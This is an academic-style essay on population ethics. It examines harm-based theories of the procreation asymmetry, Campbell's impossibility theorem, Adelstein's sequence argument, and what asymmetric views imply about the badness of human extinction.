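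Abelard Podgorski's theory treats a choice as a tournament that compares options in pairs. If you exist in both options, you have a complaint against the one in which you are worse off. If you exist in only one, you have a complaint against it if your life there is bad. If your life there is good, you have no complaint, and your wellbeing helps to answer other people's complaints against that option. One option defeats another if the unanswered complaints against it are weaker. An option is permissible unless some other option "covers" it, by defeating both it and everything it defeats. When three options defeat one another in a cycle, none covers another, so all three are permissible.

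Thornley's counterexample begins with two options. The first gives Amy a life at welfare level 100, and the second creates Bobby at 2 but lowers Amy to 0. Amy's complaint of 100 against the second far exceeds Bobby's answer of 2, so we must choose the first. Thornley then adds a third option, which creates Bobby alone at 1. The second option defeats the third, because Bobby is better off by 1 in the second. The first does not defeat the third, because they have nobody in common and neither contains a bad life. The first therefore no longer defeats everything the second defeats, so it no longer covers the second, which becomes permissible.

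Bobby's life at 2 is "impairable", meaning that another available option would have made it worse. Thornley calls the problem impairable-life acceptance. It seems worse than the problem for Horton's theory, since we are permitted to ruin Amy's life merely because we could also have given Bobby a slightly worse life.

### Campbell's impossibility theorem

Campbell argues that no further repair will succeed. In the next case, Ella exists whatever we do, and *n* other people exist only if we create them:

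| Option | Ella | *n* others |
|---|---|---|
| Ella alone | −9 | never exist |
| Modest lives | 1 | 1 |
| Unequal lives | −10 | 1,000 |

Even when *n* is 1, McDermott's and Horton's theories permit "Ella alone", the only outcome in which everyone's life is bad. On McDermott's theory, Ella cannot object to "Ella alone", because it harms her by only 10, whereas "modest lives" would harm the other person by 999. On Horton's theory, the other person can reasonably object to "modest lives", and this blocks Ella's objection.

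Campbell proves that the following five conditions cannot all be true. They apply to choices that affect only how many people exist, who they are and how well off they are, but not to choices between different possible people.

- Harmless Permission: an option that results in no comparative or existential harm is permissible. All harm-based theories of the asymmetry accept this.
- Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition: an option is wrong if everyone in it has a bad life and we could instead give all of them, and some extra people, equally good lives.
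- Less-Improvable Life Acceptance: suppose we may choose A over B when these are the only options, and A harms at most one person, who would be even worse off under B. Adding further options cannot then oblige us to choose B, so long as A still harms nobody except that person.
- Limit Permissible Harm: a permissible option cannot harm arbitrarily many more people than the alternatives do, and harm each of them by arbitrarily more.
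- No Dilemmas: in choices like this one, at least one option is permissible.

The proof has five steps.

1. Make *n* and the others' wellbeing under "unequal lives" so large that Limit Permissible Harm rules out "modest lives".
2. Suppose for a moment that "modest lives" is unavailable. "Ella alone" then harms nobody, since Ella's only alternative is −10. By Harmless Permission it is permissible, so we need not choose "unequal lives".
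3. Make "modest lives" available again. "Ella alone" now harms Ella, but she would be even worse off under "unequal lives". By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, we still need not choose "unequal lives".
4. By No Dilemmas, something is permissible. Since "unequal lives" is not the only permissible option, either "Ella alone" or "modest lives" must be permissible.
5. But Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition rules out "Ella alone", and we have already ruled out "modest lives". This is a contradiction.

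The first step needs limits on harm that are the same for every choice. Campbell's formal wording lets the limits vary with the options, so a defender could always set them too high to matter. Campbell clearly intends the limits to be fixed, and the proof works if they are.

### Which condition to give up

Campbell thinks the least promising response is to deny No Dilemmas, because nothing about Ella's case independently suggests that every option is wrong. The next least promising is to permit "Ella alone", as McDermott's and Horton's theories do.

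A defender who rejects Less-Improvable Life Acceptance must explain how the availability of "modest lives" could oblige us to choose "unequal lives", which is worse for Ella than "Ella alone". Campbell builds a possible explanation on Theron Pummer's distinction between requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, and permitting reasons, which can only stop an act from being wrong. Suppose harm gives us requiring reasons and the happiness of new people gives us permitting reasons. Harm to Ella then counts against both "Ella alone" and "unequal lives", but only "unequal lives" adds happy people, whose happiness neutralizes the reason against it. "Unequal lives" might then be the option we must choose.

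Pummer denies that permitting reasons can create obligations in this indirect way, and Campbell shows that if they could, the asymmetry would fail. In one example, we can leave Georgia's welfare at 100 and create nobody, raise it to 101 by creating Hank at −1,000, or leave it at 100 and create Irving at 1,000. Georgia loses 1 unless we create Hank, but Irving's happiness would neutralize that loss if we created him. We would therefore have to create Irving instead of nobody, though his happy life is the only difference between those two outcomes. A defender could restrict the asymmetry to choices with exactly two options, but it is hard to see why Irving's happiness should matter more just because we could also have created Hank.

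Campbell thinks the least bad response is to reject Limit Permissible Harm. A defender could hold that harm to people who will exist anyway takes absolute priority over comparative harm to people we create with good lives. "Modest lives" would then be obligatory no matter how many people could have had a welfare level of 1,000 instead of 1. After all, those people benefit in a sense by existing with good lives.

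But the priority has unacceptable results in other cases. Suppose Josie can be at 100 with nobody added, at 101 with *n* people added at 1, or at 99 with *n* people added at 99, as in Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. If Josie has absolute priority, we must create the *n* people at 1, even though we could have given everyone 99.

A defender might give priority only to people whose lives would otherwise be bad, which covers Ella but not Josie. This is more plausible, but the theorem holds for any positive numbers in place of 9 and 1. Even if Ella's gain were only from −0.01 to 0.01, the restricted priority would require any number of people to forgo any amount of happiness for that gain.

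Rejecting Harmless Permission also has uncomfortable implications. The total view rejects it, and when the only options are "Ella alone" and "unequal lives", this view requires us to make a miserable person more miserable to create happy people.

Campbell has proved the theorem only for harm-based explanations. He expects the problem to arise for any theory of the asymmetry, because the proof uses Harmless Permission only to show that we need not make Ella worse off to create happy people when there is no other option. If we need not create happy people at all, it is hard to see how we could be required to harm someone to do so. That seems right, and it would apply to Frick's conditional reasons too. Even then, the asymmetry would conflict with four further conditions taken together, so a defender could keep it by denying one of them. An earlier version of the paper by Campbell and Kaczmarek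 (2024), also called *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, used three conditions to criticize the view that having children is wrong because of the emissions it causes.

### Choice dependence and the Parent Trap

Some defenders accept choice dependence, the view that what an agent is permitted to do depends on what the agent actually does, not just on what the agent could do. The best-known example is moral actualism, on which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would have been better overall for the people who actually exist. If you have the Wretched Child, the child is actual and you have acted wrongly. If you don't have the Happy Child, there is no actual child for whom you could have done better.

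The theory also implies that if you don't have the Wretched Child, having that child would have been permissible, because the child is then not actual. Caspar Hare avoids this by judging each act by its effects on the people who would exist if you did it. Jack Spencer favours "stable" options, each of which is best both for the people who actually exist and for those who would exist if you chose that option.

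Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The Parent Trap* that all these theories fail in the following case. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable, but having even a miserable child would meet her emotional needs. A cure would give the child, Pebbles, a happy life but place a great burden on Wilma.

| Option | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | never exists |
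| Have a miserable child | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have a happy child | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, only her wellbeing counts, and she acts wrongly because she would have been better off with a miserable child. If she has a miserable child, both of them count, and she again acts wrongly because their total is 11, less than the 12 they would have had with the cure. She can avoid wrongdoing only by taking the cure and having a happy child, which leaves her 8 worse off than staying childless would. Without the option of a miserable child, she could have permissibly stayed childless, so adding an impermissible option has created a duty to have a happy child even though this makes her worse off.

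Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that the result is just as implausible when a stranger makes the choice and Wilma bears the loss of wellbeing, so one can't defend it by replying that Wilma is permitted to give her own wellbeing extra weight.

They also try two revisions of Spencer's theory. When no option is stable, one revision permits them all, and the other permits an option only if it loses to an alternative that itself loses to something else. Staying childless loses to having a miserable child, which loses to taking the cure, so both revisions let Wilma stay childless. But suppose there is no cure, the child's life would be hellish, and having the child would make Wilma slightly better off. If she has the child, neither option is stable and each loses to the other, so both revisions permit what she has done. Both therefore give up the other half of the asymmetry, that it is wrong to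 have a child whose life would be miserable.

Theories that depend only on the available options do better here. If Wilma must minimize total harm, for example, she should stay childless, which harms her by 2, since having a miserable child would harm Pebbles by 11 and taking the cure would harm Wilma by 10. But these theories have a related difficulty. Suppose Wilma can stay childless only by first destroying the cure. Once she has destroyed it, having the miserable child would harm Pebbles by only 1, because the alternative is now never existing, while staying childless would still harm Wilma by 2. Wilma is now required to have the miserable child, so she cannot permissibly complete a plan that was permissible when she began.

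Campbell and Kaczmarek suggest that a defender could accept this or reject the verdicts that lead to it. It seems better to deny that Wilma is ever required to have a miserable child for so small a gain, but then the defender can no longer simply add up harms and choose the smallest total.

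## From these arguments to the value of future generations

Totalists believe that human extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Anyone who thinks adding happy people is neutral will disagree, so Broome's argument against neutrality seems to support the totalist view. The full inference has five steps.

1. If adding happy people is neutral, extinction removes nothing of value by preventing future lives.
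2. But adding people is neutral at one level of lifetime wellbeing at most. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse.
3. If humanity survives, a vast number of people will live in the future, most of them above the neutral level.
4. The value of their lives adds up.
5. Extinction would therefore be an immense loss.

Broome's argument supplies the second step, provided we also reject Rabinowicz's defence of greedy neutrality. It does not supply the third or fourth. Broome says we are not even clear whether to count additions to the population as good or bad. The first step doesn't settle this either, because a change that isn't neutral could be for the worse.

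The third step combines a claim about the number of future people with a claim about their wellbeing. The first is easier to defend. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, note that the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, and that stars could keep forming for trillions. But a large population magnifies losses as well as gains. If the neutral level is 5 and future lives average 7, each adds 2 on average, and extinction is an immense loss. With an average of 4, each subtracts 1, so extinction prevents an immense harm. Even if most lives are above the neutral level, a minority far below it could outweigh them. Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we seem to be largely or wholly ignorant of the long-term future's net value.

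The fourth step also needs its own defence. Broome's argument allows the neutral level to depend on how many other people there are and how well off they are. On the average view, for example, the neutral level is the average wellbeing of everyone else. If ten billion people have lives at 60, adding a trillion more at 60 leaves the average unchanged and makes the world no better. This view has a single neutral level, as Broome requires, but it implies that a long and happy future might add no value. Parfit's two Hells and other good objections to the average view are separate from the argument against neutrality.

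If all the steps hold, the stakes are enormous. In the working-paper version of his article, Thomas (2019) imagines a future containing 100 billion billion flourishing people. On the total view, a one-in-a-billion chance of securing that future instead of extinction is worth 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive.

### Adelstein's sequence argument

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, argues more directly that happy lives add value, using a case with two buttons. The first button creates a happy person who will live for 70 years and gives a 70-year-old stranger one more year of life. The second cancels the stranger's extra year before it begins and lets the new person live to 90 instead.

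| | Stranger's extra years | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Press neither | 0 | never exists |
| Press the first | 1 | lives to 70 |
| Press both | 0 | lives to 90 |

It seems we should press the first button, which benefits the stranger and harms nobody. After that, it seems we should press the second, which replaces one extra year for the stranger with twenty for someone who will now exist anyway. But the only result of pressing both is an additional happy person.

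Adelstein turns this into an argument with three principles:

- Generative Improvement: we should press a button that benefits an existing person and creates a happy one, even if the second button will then become available.
- Modification Improvement: we should then press a second button that withdraws the existing person's benefit and gives the new person a benefit many times larger.
- Sequential Desirability: if we should press a series of buttons, we should also press a single button with the same effects.

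It follows that we have most reason to press a button that does nothing except create a happy person, but not that we have a duty to procreate.

A shorter version of the argument compares the value of outcomes. The world is better if only the first button is pressed than if neither is, and better still if both are pressed. By transitivity, the world is better if both are pressed than if neither is, although the only difference is one extra happy person.

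A defender of the neutral range will reject the first comparison. If adding a person who lives to 70 is incommensurate with adding nobody, a small bonus for a stranger need not make the addition an improvement. Adelstein replies that many philosophers think rational preferences must rank every pair of options. He also appeals to the principle that if one thing is F and another is not, the first is more F than the second. Helping a stranger is worthwhile and, according to the asymmetry, creating a happy person is not. So helping the stranger should be more worthwhile, but on the defender's view the two are incommensurate.

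This second answer will not persuade anyone who has already accepted greedy neutrality, since it is an objection to the same feature of the view. Adelstein's better point sharpens Broome's charge that the appeal to incommensurateness is ad hoc. If we stipulate that the new person never suffers, there seems to be no reason against pressing the first button.

### Looking ahead to the second button

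Another reply uses backward induction, which means working out what we will do later and using that to decide what to do now. We can foresee that if we press the first button, we will then press the second. The result will be an extra happy person and no benefit for the stranger, so we have no reason to press the first button.

Adelstein objects that it is odd to refuse a good option because it will lead to another good option. It can be sensible to refuse a first drink because we expect to have a tenth, but only because the tenth would be a mistake, and by hypothesis pressing the second button is not a mistake. The reply also leads people to choose worse buttons. Suppose one button gives an existing person and a new person 10 units each and makes the second button available, while another gives them 8 units each and doesn't. Someone who reasons backwards will choose the button that gives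 8, even though they could have pressed the better button and stopped there.

A defender of the asymmetry might do better to reject Sequential Desirability and accept that we should press both buttons. Thomas's theories show how to do this by comparing options in pairs and then applying a method from voting theory. An option is impermissible if a chain of reasons leads from it to another option and no equally strong chain leads back. In Adelstein's case, a reason worth one year leads from pressing neither button to pressing only the first, and a reason worth nineteen years leads from there to pressing both. No chain leads back, so we must press both when all three options are available. But if the only options are doing nothing and pressing a single button that creates a person who will live to 90, either is permissible.

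Adelstein calls it absurd that we should press two buttons but need not lower a paperclip that presses both at once. On Thomas's theories, however, we may leave the paperclip alone only when it is our sole alternative to doing nothing. If the two buttons are also available, we should lower it. This option-set dependence has the drawback that Campbell identified, because the availability of an option that we should not choose (pressing the first button and stopping) obliges us to create a happy person.

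This reply does not work against the version about outcomes, since Thomas agrees that "better than" is transitive. Someone who thinks that happy lives never make the world better must therefore rely on incommensurateness, while someone who holds only that we have no reason to create them has more possible replies.

### Every happy life, or only very good ones?

Adelstein's stronger and weaker premises have different implications for future generations. The stronger premises are that we should do anything that benefits some people and harms nobody, and that we should always give a benefit to our own future child rather than a smaller one to a stranger. With Sequential Desirability, they imply that we should create anyone whose life would be worth living, even if it contains only as much happiness as ten minutes of eating chocolate. This includes lives with a great deal of suffering, because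 a further button could give the new person 46 units of happiness along with 45 of suffering, which leaves that person better off.

Adelstein extends the conclusion to procreation that makes existing people worse off. Suppose we create someone with 50 units of happiness and 49.9 of suffering, and can then spare them 40 units of suffering by enduring 39 ourselves. If each step is worth taking, so is a single act with the same result. In general, it is worth creating a person whenever the wellbeing we lose is less than that person's net wellbeing.

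Like the total view, this conclusion leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives. If it is always an improvement to lower their wellbeing slightly to add someone whose life contains slightly more wellbeing than they lose in total, we can keep making such improvements until everyone has a life barely worth living. Adelstein says we can accept this result, as many philosophers do, or rely on the weaker premises instead.

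The weaker premises require only that *some* benefit to an existing person is large enough to make the first button worth pressing, and that *some* benefit to the new person is large enough to justify withdrawing it. They are very hard to deny, but compatible with a wide neutral range. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 100 happy years. By the summing rule used earlier, creating someone who lives for 70 happy years is an improvement only if it also gives existing people more than 30. If it gives them 31, a second button that withdraws those years must give the new person more than 31, say 40. The person we end up creating then has 110 happy years, which was already above the neutral range.

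So the weaker argument shows that a sufficiently good life adds value, not that every happy life does. This is still enough to refute the view that no life, however good, adds value. A defender of that view could avoid this by letting the neutral range extend upwards without limit, but Thomas points out that we would then never have to create extra people, however much this would benefit those who exist anyway. A defender could also hold that wellbeing has a maximum, and that no possible life is good enough to complete the sequence. Adelstein answers with a concrete case in which the first button gives an existing person 70 more happy years and the second gives the new person 300 instead. Both buttons seem worth pressing. But hardly anything follows about ordinary lives of 80 years, and the totalist's inference depends on whether the lives people will actually live are good enough.

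### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilization began only a few thousand years ago and could last a very long time if anyone survives.

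Parfit based this judgement on more than the total view. He observed that utilitarians would accept it because of the happiness that would be lost, and others because they care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world.

The comparison also assumes that the survivors' descendants would repopulate the Earth. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, grant the total view but challenge this assumption. In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their own income and wealth, not on the size of the economy. If a war destroys people and capital in the same proportion, the survivors have as many children as they would have had without it, and the population stays smaller by that proportion forever. A war that kills 99% of people would then prevent 99% of future lives, and killing the remaining 1% would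 prevent only the other 1%. The population does recover in a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit its size. Over millions of years a growing population would presumably reach such a limit, so Parfit's comparison may well hold. Even if it doesn't, the objection implies that the smaller catastrophe is worse, not that extinction is less bad.

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the best-known recent case for giving great weight to future generations. Its central argument is that future people matter, that there could be very many of them, and that we can affect how well their lives go. MacAskill regards this as common sense, whereas Epoché Magazine's *The Aporetics of Longtermism* (2022) objects that it depends on doubtful utilitarian assumptions. But the asymmetry allows us to care about improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. Forethought's *Beyond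 Existential Risk* likewise says that strong longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter most, follows from many moral views besides the total view.

MacAskill needs more than the central argument to show that extinction would be a great loss because of the people who would never live. He uses arguments like Broome's against neutrality to conclude that adding people whose lives are sufficiently good makes the world better. He also argues that the future is likely to be good, because people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things that way. This gives some reason for optimism, though much suffering, such as that in factory farming, is a side effect that nobody pursues.

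### Why would extinction be bad?

In a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover, everyone can take a pill that makes their own life as good as possible but leaves them infertile. If everyone takes it, nobody dies early and everyone alive is better off, but humanity ends. McMahan thinks this would be worse than humanity continuing, and infers that the explanation of why it is worse must refer to the people who could have had good lives.

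Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines this explanation. She accepts that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, whichever world turns out to be actual, and that a happy life benefits the person who receives it. She denies that these claims alone show that extinction is bad, because that conclusion also requires the premise that missing out on existence counts against an outcome as other losses do. Roberts prefers what she calls the loss distinction thesis, on which a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. Like Parfit's Narrow Principle, this thesis counts the Wretched Child's misery but not the happiness that the Happy Child misses by never existing.

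McMahan also argues against this with a case in which we could populate a distant planet with a great many people, knowing that most will have good lives and a much smaller number will have bad ones. If the bad lives count against doing so and the good lives don't count in favor, we must leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that we should consider each possible person's prospects, which are a high chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one. Roberts argues that we may take such a gamble for our own child, so we may take it here.

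This reply makes populating the planet permissible, but Roberts still ranks the resulting world, with its miserable minority, below the empty one. Since any long human future will contain some miserable lives, the same reasoning seems to imply that extinction would, other things equal, be the better outcome, even though choosing survival is permissible. The reply also depends on our not knowing which embryos would have miserable lives. If we knew, and could not leave them behind, those people would have no good prospects to justify creating them.

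McMahan's own position also faces a problem. In a passage that Roberts quotes, he admits that if the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, we have a duty to procreate much more often than most people would accept. A totalist can partly escape this problem by replying that even weak reasons add up, since extinction involves vastly more lives than any couple's decision, but this again assumes that such reasons can be added.

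Frick rejects the choice between these options. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that we should respond to this value by helping humanity survive, not by maximizing the number of happy lives. This would explain what is wrong with the infertility pill without giving the couple a reason to have the Happy Child. It also blocks McMahan's inference that the explanation must refer to the people who will never exist.

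But the reason Frick describes does not grow in proportion to the number of people who could live, because humanity survives whether the future contains a trillion people or a trillion trillion. Thomas makes a similar point about any value in humanity's survival that goes beyond people's welfare. Such value might mean that we ought to make sacrifices to prevent extinction, but nothing like those the total view would demand.

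### What asymmetric theories imply about extinction

Thomas asks what follows if we set such values aside and consider only people's wellbeing. A crude theory of the asymmetry seems to favour extinction, for the reason McMahan gives. Thomas answers with a distinction like Pummer's between requiring and permitting reasons. On this view, the happiness of most future people can make it permissible, but never obligatory, to create a population that includes some miserable people.

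He develops four theories, which differ in two ways. A theory is "soft" if creating happy people can also justify making people who exist anyway worse off, and "hard" if it can't. A theory is "wide" if it implies that we should create better-off people instead of different, worse-off people, as most of us believe in non-identity cases, and "narrow" if it doesn't.

Thomas then considers three policies. The status quo will probably lead to a great future, with small and equal chances of extinction and of a "drab" future. The drab future has as many people as the great one, but their lives are on average barely worth living and some are bad. The other two policies are interventions that place the same burden on present people. One replaces the possible extinction with a great future, and the other replaces the possible drab future with a great one. Thomas assumes that the total view would permit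 either intervention and forbid the status quo.

| Theory | Keep the status quo | Prevent extinction | Improve the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Narrow, hard | forbidden | forbidden | required |
| Wide, hard | forbidden | forbidden | required |
| Wide, soft | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

None of these theories requires us to prevent extinction, and the hard ones forbid doing so when we could improve the drab future instead. More surprisingly, all four forbid the status quo, mainly because the drab future contains many bad lives. Thomas assumes that the badness of these lives, weighted by the small chance that they will occur, exceeds the loss to present people. He tentatively rejects another version of the narrow, hard theory that would require us to keep the status quo. In a 2019 talk on the paper, he concludes that a great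 many views will support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even at some sacrifice to people alive now.

The published article develops only two theories, and in it Thomas argues that creating good lives can justify, but not require, doing harm. This favours the soft theories, which permit but do not require us to burden present people to prevent extinction. All these verdicts concern cases where preventing extinction is a net burden on existing people. If extinction would kill them, their own interests could easily outweigh the burden, and even the hard theories would then give us a strong reason to prevent it.
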